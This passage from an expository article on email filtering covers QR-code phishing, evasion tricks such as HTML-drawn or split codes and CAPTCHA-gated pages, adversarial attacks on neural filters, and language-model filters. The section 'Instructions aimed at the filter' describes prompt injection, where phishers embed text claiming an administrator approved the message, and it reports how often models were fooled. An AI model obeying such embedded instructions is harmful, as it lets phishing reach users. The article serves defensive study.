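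Scanning the code also moves the visit to a phone. Gandhi (2023), in *Protect your organizations against QR code phishing with Defender for Office 365*, gives this as one of the two main reasons attackers use QR codes, the other being that the codes carry a web address, the most common means of stealing login details. An office computer may have software that blocks known phishing sites, and the company's network may record or stop the connection. An employee's own phone often has neither protection. Cisco Talos' *Malicious QR codes* notes that the phone's traffic usually goes over the cellular network, so the company's security staff may get no warning of the visit. The phone's small screen also makes a fake address harder to spot.

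Gandhi dates the sudden increase to mid-September 2023. Microsoft admitted a year later that its customers had received more malicious mail for several months while it adapted its filter. It explained that email services at the time did not usually analyze every image in every message.

### What decoding changed

The filter finds the QR code in the image, decodes the address and runs the same checks on it as on any other link. These include looking it up in lists of known phishing sites and opening the page in a sandbox.

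The victim's phone has to read the QR code, so the spammer can't distort it until it is unreadable to machines. Image spammers could exploit the difference between human eyesight and OCR, but a filter can in principle read any QR code that a phone can decode, provided it detects the code.

Filters can't block every message with a QR code. Cisco Talos estimated in November 2024 that QR codes appeared in 0.01% to 0.2% of all email and that about 60% of those messages were spam. The rest included event invitations and business signatures.

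Microsoft's figures are the longest series available, but the company sells the filter that produced them. The table shows Microsoft's monthly totals for 2026 converted to daily averages.

| Month | QR phishing messages detected per day | Where the codes were |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | about 3 million | message body |
| March 2024 | 179,000 | not stated |
| January 2026 | 245,000 | mostly attachments |
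| March 2026 | 603,000 | about 95% in attachments |
| June 2026 | 277,000 | almost all in attachments |

Microsoft attributes the fall in early 2024 to its new image detection, which it says forced attackers to change tactics. Detections could also have fallen because the filter was missing more messages, but later figures support Microsoft's explanation for codes in the message body. In March 2026 these made up only 5% of the total, or about 30,000 a day, compared with 3 million in December 2023, a very large drop even if Microsoft changed its counting method in between.

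Many phishers had moved the QR code into an attachment. TechRadar's *PDF documents are being hijacked with malicious QR codes* reports that Barracuda found over half a million messages with codes in PDF files between June and September 2024. Filters by then scanned pictures in the message, but many did not yet scan inside PDFs. Image spammers had also switched to PDFs in the summer of 2007. Their PDF spam almost vanished within weeks, but PDFs still carried 58% of QR phishing in June 2026, and Word files another 40%.

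Counts of messages with malicious QR codes kept rising and falling after filters learned to decode the images. Kaspersky (2026), another seller of filters, detected 46,969 such messages in August 2025 and 249,723 in November. In Microsoft's data, the number more than doubled between January and March 2026, then fell by more than half by June.

Microsoft links the second fall to its action in March against Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out ready-made phishing sites. *Email threat landscape* (2026) puts Tycoon2FA's share of QR campaigns at 20% in March and 14% in June. If its campaigns were of average size, the drop in them accounts for only about a quarter of the decline. The takedown may have discouraged other phishers too, but Microsoft's figures don't show what caused the rest.

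### Codes without a picture

Once filters could decode QR codes in images, some phishers began drawing the codes with HTML instead. *A phishing campaign with QR codes rendered using an HTML table* (Kopriva, 2026) describes messages sent between December 22 and 26, 2025, that reached the inbox of the SANS Internet Storm Center. Each code was a table of small black and white cells. A phone could scan it from the screen, but a filter that examined only image files had nothing to decode.

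The Tycoon phishing kit could already draw QR codes with tables by January 2026, according to Barracuda's *Email Threat Radar* (2026), so phishers did not need to build the tables themselves. Phishers have also drawn the codes with text characters. Cisco Talos found such codes in 2024, and Kaspersky reported more in June 2026. Kaspersky noted that spammers had made pictures out of text symbols in the 2000s.

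Other kits keep the image but make it harder to interpret. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) describes one called Gabagool, which splits a QR code into two images and places them together in the message. Neither half looks like a QR code to a filter that checks them separately. Another kit, Tycoon, puts one code inside another. The outer code leads to the phishing site and the inner one to Google, so a scanner could read two different addresses from what looks like one code.

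Rendering the message handles most of these variations, because tables, characters and adjoining pictures all form an ordinary QR code on the screen. The filter can then scan an image of the rendered message, as the victim's phone does. For a nested code, it can decode and check both addresses. Barracuda recommends rendering attachments too, because most of the codes are now in them.

### After the filter has read the link

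Decoding the address in a QR code is useful only if the filter can identify where the address leads. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that codes in recent campaigns usually led to a redirect before the phishing site. The redirect was often on a legitimate website, so a filter that checked only the first address would find a trustworthy name.

Phishers also vary the link from one recipient to the next. In Kopriva's samples, almost every link contained the recipient's email address. In a tax-themed campaign described by Microsoft, each recipient got a different document with a different code, so a signature of one attachment would not match the next. But all the links in Kopriva's samples used the same registered domain, so a filter that could read the codes could have stopped them by blocking that domain.

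When a filter's sandbox follows a redirect to the final page, it may reach a CAPTCHA, which phishers now use to keep out automated scanners. The scanner may see only the puzzle, while a victim who solves it gets the fake login page. Microsoft counted 11.9 million phishing messages that led to CAPTCHA pages in March 2026, the most in at least a year. By June the number had fallen to 2.2 million. Tycoon2FA had hosted more than three quarters of these pages at the end of 2025, so its decline explains much more of this fall than of the fall in QR codes.

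### Pictures that contain code

An SVG file describes a picture in text, as a set of lines and shapes, and can also contain links and program code. When a recipient opens one expecting an image, the file loads in a web browser, which can run the code and open a fake login page. A filter will miss the attack if it treats the attachment as an ordinary picture or checks only the links in the message itself.

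Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes a campaign in which attackers disguised the code inside an SVG file with business terms, probably with help from a language model. Microsoft detected and blocked the campaign. A much larger one followed in February 2026, when attackers sent 1.2 million messages to users at more than 53,000 organizations in three days. The attachments posed as invoices, pension documents or voice messages, and each file name contained an encoded form of the recipient's address. Opening the file led to a CAPTCHA and then to a fake login page.

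Filters can respond by treating an SVG file as a program, reading its code and opening it in a sandbox. SVG files fell from 23% of malicious attachments in July 2025 to about 7% in the second quarter of 2026, but it is hard to tell how much this defense helped, because Microsoft connects the decline to Tycoon2FA, which had favored the format.

Some phishers returned to SVG files that same quarter. Among messages leading to CAPTCHA pages, the share with SVG files rose from 5% in April to 26% in June. The total number of these messages fell quickly, but the number with SVG files still grew from roughly 400,000 to 570,000. Microsoft had noted earlier in the year that phishers kept switching between file types, apparently to see which got through.

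Calendar invitations may be the next format to spread. They made up only about 4% of malicious attachments, but their number nearly quadrupled in June 2026. Mail programs can put an invitation's malicious link in the recipient's calendar even if the recipient never opens the file.

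## Neural and language-model filters under attack

After a filter renders a message and decodes its links, it judges the wording. The owner of a naive Bayes filter can check its list of word weights to see why "meeting" helped a message through, but a neural network has no such list. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, or row of numbers, then combines the vectors in several layers of arithmetic to produce the probability of spam. A word's effect depends on its neighbors, so "order" can raise the score in "order today" and lower it in "in order to".

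Padding spam with innocent words is less reliable against a neural network than against naive Bayes. In naive Bayes, the word "meeting" lowers the spam score by the same amount in any message, but a network can learn that a sales pitch followed by unrelated office words is typical of spam. Spammers can still search for words that lower a network's spam score by sending it test messages. This method found such words for the filters trained on Hotmail messages without access to their weights. A language model used as a filter also has a weakness that older filters lacked, because it may follow a spammer's instructions in the message as well as its owner's.

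### Misspelled words

Many neural filters have a fixed vocabulary. If a spammer writes "watches" as "wa7ches" and that spelling isn't in the vocabulary, the filter drops the word or treats it as unknown, and loses the evidence that "watches" would have provided.

In November 2023, Google announced that Gmail had begun using RETVec, a text encoder that needs no vocabulary. It converts a word's characters into numeric codes, which a small neural network compresses into a vector. Google's researchers trained the network to give a word and its misspelled versions nearly the same vector, so the classifier receives almost the same input for "watches" and "wa7ches". According to Google, the change raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the computation the model needed by 83%. These are relative changes, so they don't show how much spam still got through.

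In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) used a program to correct spelling and split run-together words, such as "apayment", before classifying the text. They trained classifiers on phishing messages from 2005 to 2014, tested them on later ones, and reached an accuracy of 94.3%. A filter that labelled every message legitimate would have scored 83.3% on the same mail. All the legitimate messages came from Enron and were more than 20 years old, so the classifiers may partly have learned to tell one collection from another.

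Repairing a word also removes the evidence that somebody disguised it, unless the filter counts the corrections it makes.

Spammers can now easily evade all of these defenses by using a language model to reword an advertisement in perfect spelling, which leaves no misspellings to repair.

### Attacks on six neural filters

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained six neural filters on three public collections of mail and attacked them by altering characters, words and sentences. All six were more than 97% accurate on unaltered mail from the Enron collection, which combines employees' mail with spam from other sources.

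The attacker first has to decide which words to change. One of the filters was an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. The researchers gave it single words and recorded the spam probability it assigned to each, which they call the word's "spam weight". In effect, this reconstructs the list of word weights that a neural network doesn't have, using one query per word.

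They compared this with two other methods. One replaces each word in a message with an unknown one and measures how much the score changes. The other uses attention weights, which indicate how heavily a network draws on each word. A spammer who sees only the filter's verdicts could not obtain these weights. Both methods take context into account, but deleting the words they chose left the LSTM's accuracy above 96%, while deleting the words with the highest spam weights reduced it from 98.6% to 65.4%. The replacement method also took hours, compared with less than a minute for spam weights.

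The table shows accuracy on the Enron collection after the researchers altered words chosen by their spam weights.

| Filter | No attack | Word replaced by an unknown one | Word deleted | Random letters inserted | Synonym used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 65.4% | 64.4% | 96.3% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 79.9% | 97.4% |
| Simple network | 98.4% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 96.8% |
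| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 97.1% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 96.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 81.3% | 63.7% | 93.8% |

(A transformer compares all the words of a text with one another. DistilBERT is a compact transformer that had already learned from a large amount of general text.)

For the first five filters, inserting letters into a word had almost the same effect as deleting it, probably because these filters look words up in a fixed vocabulary and ignore misspelled ones. Insertion hurt DistilBERT much more than deletion did, possibly because DistilBERT breaks unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, and random letters produce misleading pieces. An encoder like RETVec is designed to address this weakness, but the study did not test one.

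Replacing words with synonyms did little to weaken the filters, partly because the researchers' word list had no synonyms for many of the chosen words. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the filters would handle thorough rewording.

Some rows in the published sentence-level results repeat figures from other rows, so not all the results are usable. The results for the LSTM, the simple network and the transformer are consistent. Adding one innocent sentence to each spam message lowered these filters' accuracy by between 0.1 and 7.2 percentage points. Adding a spammy sentence to each legitimate message lowered accuracy much more, to 56% for the transformer, but spammers cannot carry out this attack because they cannot edit other people's mail.

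The same problem affects the word and character tests, in which the researchers altered both spam and legitimate messages. Their text and tables are inconsistent about which kind of mistake became more common. The figures show how far accuracy fell, but not how much more spam would have reached the inbox.

### Whether the payload survived

Hotoğlu and colleagues removed all links and numbers from the messages before training and testing, so spam meant to send readers to a website had lost its link before the attack began. Deleting the words with the highest spam weights would often remove the offer too, as when "Cheap watches, order today" loses the word "watches".

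Inserted letters can also make a word hard to recognize. In one of the researchers' examples, "localhost" becomes "loscahblhost". Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether an altered message is still spam. Their results show how sensitive the filters are to particular words, but a spammer who has to keep the message working would evade them less often.

### Spam written by language models

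The researchers also had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, write 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones, and used them to test the filters they had trained on the Enron collection. DistilBERT classified 71.0% of the messages correctly. The other five filters scored between 32.2% and 45.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The filters may have failed mainly because the messages were unlike the early-2000s mail they were trained on, rather than because AI wrote the messages. The generated spam openly offered half-price electronics and free trips to the Maldives, and the legitimate messages were about team picnics and project meetings. Cao and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they moved filters between collections that all predated language models.

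In the best-known field estimate, *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues at Columbia University and Barracuda estimated that by April 2025 AI had written about 51% of the spam that Barracuda detected, but only about 14% of the messages used in business email compromise. They treated mail from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written, which let them measure how often their detectors mistook human writing for AI writing. The estimate excludes spam that Barracuda's filter missed. A fraudulent payment request may also be only a line or two long, which gives a detector little text to analyze.

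Some reported figures are higher. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on phishing written by language models, cite an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing messages. That figure covers only phishing, and it could include messages that people wrote themselves and then polished with AI.

Earlier disguises usually made an advertisement less attractive, but a language model can reword one without doing so. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked the link in personalized phishing messages written entirely by AI, about 4.5 times the rate for generic ones. Messages by human experts did about as well, so the advantage came from personalization, which the model made easy.

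### The same message reworded

Chen and colleagues changed the wording of 1,600 phishing messages and kept everything else the same, to separate the effect of rewording from that of using a new collection of messages. One version mainly replaced words with synonyms. For another, a language model could rewrite freely as long as it kept names and similar details consistent. The table shows results for four of the ten detectors, measured by a correlation that is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance.

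| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Phishing V3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Free rewriting made ScamLLM useless and seriously weakened the two best detectors, but SpamAssassin did better on the freely rewritten messages.

The researchers then compared the freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and Phishing V3 missed with those they caught. Requests to log in or check an account were 36 to 38 percentage points less common in the missed messages, requests to submit information were 31 to 39 points less common, and explicit urgency was about 15 points less common. Instructions to visit a web page were equally common in both groups. The payload constraint would lead us to expect this, because the phisher needs the victim to visit the page but doesn't have to use the usual phrases about passwords or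 deadlines.

Detection also depended on which language model wrote the phishing messages. With the same prompts, SecureNet caught only 7.4% of DeepSeek's messages, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. A detector that does well on one model's output may therefore fail on another's.

Across all of Chen and colleagues' collections, nine of the ten detectors did worse on model-written mail than on human-written mail. SecureNet's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The researchers caution that they can't attribute the whole gap to AI, because the two kinds of mail came from different collections.

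One study found that phishing messages written by people contained more persuasive language than legitimate ones. When language models wrote the mail, this difference largely disappeared, because the models made both kinds more persuasive, often changing the legitimate messages more. As more people use AI for ordinary letters, a filter that treats polished, friendly prose as suspicious will block their mail.

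### What rewording does to copies

Rewording also makes it harder for a mail service to catch spam by its resemblance to a copy already identified. This method, which the Princeton group used with pictures, doesn't depend on what spam usually says.

A simple way to measure how closely two messages resemble each other is to divide the number of distinct words they share by the number that occur in either. If a spammer adds "meeting" and "Thursday" to "Cheap watches, order today", the two versions share four of six words, so their resemblance is 0.67. A filter that treats anything above 0.5 as a copy will catch the second version. If a language model rewrites the advertisement as "Luxury timepieces at low prices until midnight", the resemblance is zero and the filter will miss it.

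Storm's templates varied a few words from a list, so most of each message stayed the same. A language model can write every copy from scratch. The filter could compare vectors that represent the meaning of the whole text. This would bring the two watch advertisements close together again, but a genuine jeweler's offer might be just as close.

The payload is harder to vary than the wording, so a service can also group messages by the domains, company names or account numbers they contain, and by the computers that sent them.

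### Language models as filters

A language model can also do the filtering. The owner instructs it to classify each message and needs no training mail. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate messages. GPT-4o was 95% accurate, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%.

Those figures do not show the models' many false positives. On a separate set of 170 legitimate messages in English, GPT-4o marked 10.0% as phishing, Claude Sonnet 4 2.4% and Grok-3 24.1%. SpamAssassin's developers aimed for 0.04%. After the researchers translated the messages into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, the averages rose to 13.7%, 24.1% and 43.3%. A service could not let any of these models block mail on its own, at least with the instructions used in the study.

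The wording of the owner's instructions affected the results considerably. A checklist of warning signs produced worse results on average than a plain request to classify the message. With the checklist, only about a third of the messages that Grok-3 marked as phishing were phishing. The comparison used only 20 phishing messages, so its results are rough at best.

Hasan and colleagues then had GPT-4o rephrase phishing messages that all three models had recognized, using professional business language and keeping every original request. This should preserve the payload better than deleting words does. Of the 189 usable rewrites, 24 got past Claude Sonnet 4, eight past GPT-4o and none past Grok-3. The models resisted rewording much better than ScamLLM did in the other study, but the two studies used different messages and styles of rewriting.

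### Instructions aimed at the filter

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the suspicious message as one stream of text, and it can process part of the message as an instruction. In an attack called *prompt injection*, the sender exploits this by writing, for example, that the task has changed or that an administrator has already approved the message. An ordinary reader would find such text odd, but the sender can hide it with the same methods used to hide good words.

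Hasan and colleagues first added one such instruction to phishing messages that they had not reworded. Grok-3 then let through 12.3% of the messages, GPT-4o let through 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 let through 1.3%. The instruction did not cause all of these errors, because Grok-3 had already misclassified 12% of the mail in the first test, which used no such instruction.

They then added six kinds of instruction to each of the 189 reworded messages. The table compares the results with those of rewording alone.

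| Model | Reworded messages let through | Reworded messages with instructions let through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 1.6% |

The instructions made the phishing easier to catch for two of the three models. A legitimate sender has no reason to tell a filter how to classify a message, so the instructions probably counted as evidence of phishing, as disguised spellings counted as evidence of spam in Graham's filter.

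The instructions in this experiment were fixed and rather blunt. A spammer with an account behind the same filter could try many versions and keep those that work, and one who sends millions of messages would gain from a success rate of even 2%. The filter's owner can remove instructions hidden from the reader by giving the model only the rendered text. The owner can also let the model add points to a message's spam score but not subtract any, so that an instruction to call the message safe cannot cancel the evidence from blocklists and link checks.

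Language models are also slow. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a filter based on GPT-4 needed a median of 5.66 seconds per message, so a large service would have to reserve it for uncertain cases.

### Checking who the sender claims to be

Phishers can reword a message endlessly, but they have to keep the claim that makes the victim trust it, such as the name of a bank whose domain they don't own. Liu and colleagues built PiMRef to check this one claim and ignore the style of the message. It works as follows:

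1. It renders the message and reads the result with OCR, which removes invisible characters and hidden text.
2. A neural network marks the words that say who the sender is and the words that ask the reader to do something.
3. The program looks up the claimed organization in a database of 3,650 names and their real email domains. If the message claims to come from a colleague, it uses the recipient's own domain.
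4. If the sender's domain doesn't match and the message asks the reader to act, the program reports it as phishing.

In one example, a message claims to come from ACM CCS, a computer security conference, but its address ends in ccs.xyz. The program can give this mismatch as its reason, which an ordinary neural filter cannot do. In a small trial, ten volunteers who saw such explanations recognized phishing more accurately and decided faster than ten who did not.

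Misspelling the name doesn't help much. The lookup uses a network that works on characters, much like RETVec, and it still matched 73% to 92% of names after various typing errors. A network that works on pieces of words matched at most 22%.

A phisher could forge the bank's real domain instead, and PiMRef would not detect it. PiMRef relies on the mail server to catch such forgeries by checking the sender against records that the domain's owner publishes.

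### How well the identity check works

Liu and colleagues used a language model to write 14,672 phishing messages tailored to the public profiles of 681 researchers. PiMRef caught 86.4% of them, while two free filters, SpamAssassin and Rspamd, caught 22 and 42 messages. The test put the free filters at a disadvantage because the messages had never been sent, so there was no sending computer to look up. But the team also sent 87 such messages to three volunteers. The university's filter caught three of these, and PiMRef caught all 87.

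They also changed the structure of 500 of the messages without changing the claimed sender. PiMRef still recognized 81.0% of these, while the GPT-4-based filter recognized 47.6%, compared with 76.0% of the full collection.

PiMRef caught between 91% and 93% of older phishing messages from public archives, and 80.5% of 1,868 recent ones received at a university. But the university's filter had already flagged all of the recent messages, so the sample contains no phishing that the filter missed.

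False positives arise when organizations send mail through somebody else's domain. For example, the US tax authority has sent newsletters through govdelivery.com, and the *Wall Street Journal* has used its parent company's domain. PiMRef wrongly flagged 250 of 90,155 legitimate messages from public collections, or about one in 360. Exempting the ten senders responsible for most of these would leave 34, or about one in 2,650, which is close to SpamAssassin's target. But the researchers picked those senders after seeing the results, and a new service would have to identify its own exemptions.

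Removing the requirement that a message contain a request raised false positives on a smaller collection from 1.2% to 13.8%. Detection on one archive fell from 91% to 65% without the check for senders posing as colleagues.

Phishers can evade the check by leaving the sender's identity vague, but vague messages deceive fewer people. Writing from a supplier's hijacked account works better, because the claimed identity then matches the domain. Some of the costliest business email compromise uses such accounts, and Liu and colleagues leave these attacks to checks on a sender's past behavior. The method also doesn't apply to ordinary advertising, which can promote a pharmacy or a share without claiming a false identity.

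In Chen and colleagues' comparison, PiMRef scored about 0.08 on both human-written and model-written mail, hardly better than chance. Their benchmark used public collections and focused on text. If many of those messages lacked a real sender's address, PiMRef could not check the claimed identity against it, which would explain the gap between the two studies. Some of the messages may also have contained no impersonation.

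### Filters that generate their own attacks

Lowd and Meek had suggested that owners attack their own filters before spammers do. *EvoMail* (2025) describes a filter that does this automatically. One part alters known spam to produce messages that the filter misses. The other analyzes those failures, stores typical examples in a limited memory and retrains the filter on them.

The filter also links each message to others with the same sender, domain, web address or attachment, so it can still connect a reworded message to an earlier campaign.

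Over ten rounds, EvoMail's F-measure rose from 0.78 to almost 0.89, while conventional filters soon stopped improving. Another test used three simulated generations of spam, which progressed from simple templates to character tricks and new domains, and then to AI-written phishing. The probability that EvoMail would score a random spam message above a random legitimate one fell from 96.4% in the first generation to 91.7% in the third. For a filter based on the language model BERT, it fell from 95.1% to 88.1%. On mail that did not change, EvoMail's advantage was small, with an accuracy of 92.8% against 92.0%.

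The legitimate messages and ordinary spam came from old collections such as Enron and Ling-Spam, and the later generations of spam were synthetic. An accuracy of 93% is also far too low for a filter that blocks mail on its own.

*EvoMail*'s rule for generating attacks rewards messages that differ from past attacks and get past the filter, and penalizes those that stray far from the spam they started from. Real spammers have no reason to stay close to an old message, as the image spammers showed. The rule also doesn't require a message to still sell or ask for anything. The easiest way to get spam past a filter is to remove the offer, which leaves a harmless message. If the filter trains on enough harmless messages labeled as spam, it will start to block legitimate mail, much as a filter does after a poisoning attack. To guard against this, the filter's owner could have people read a sample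 of the generated messages before each round of training and discard any that no longer carry a payload.
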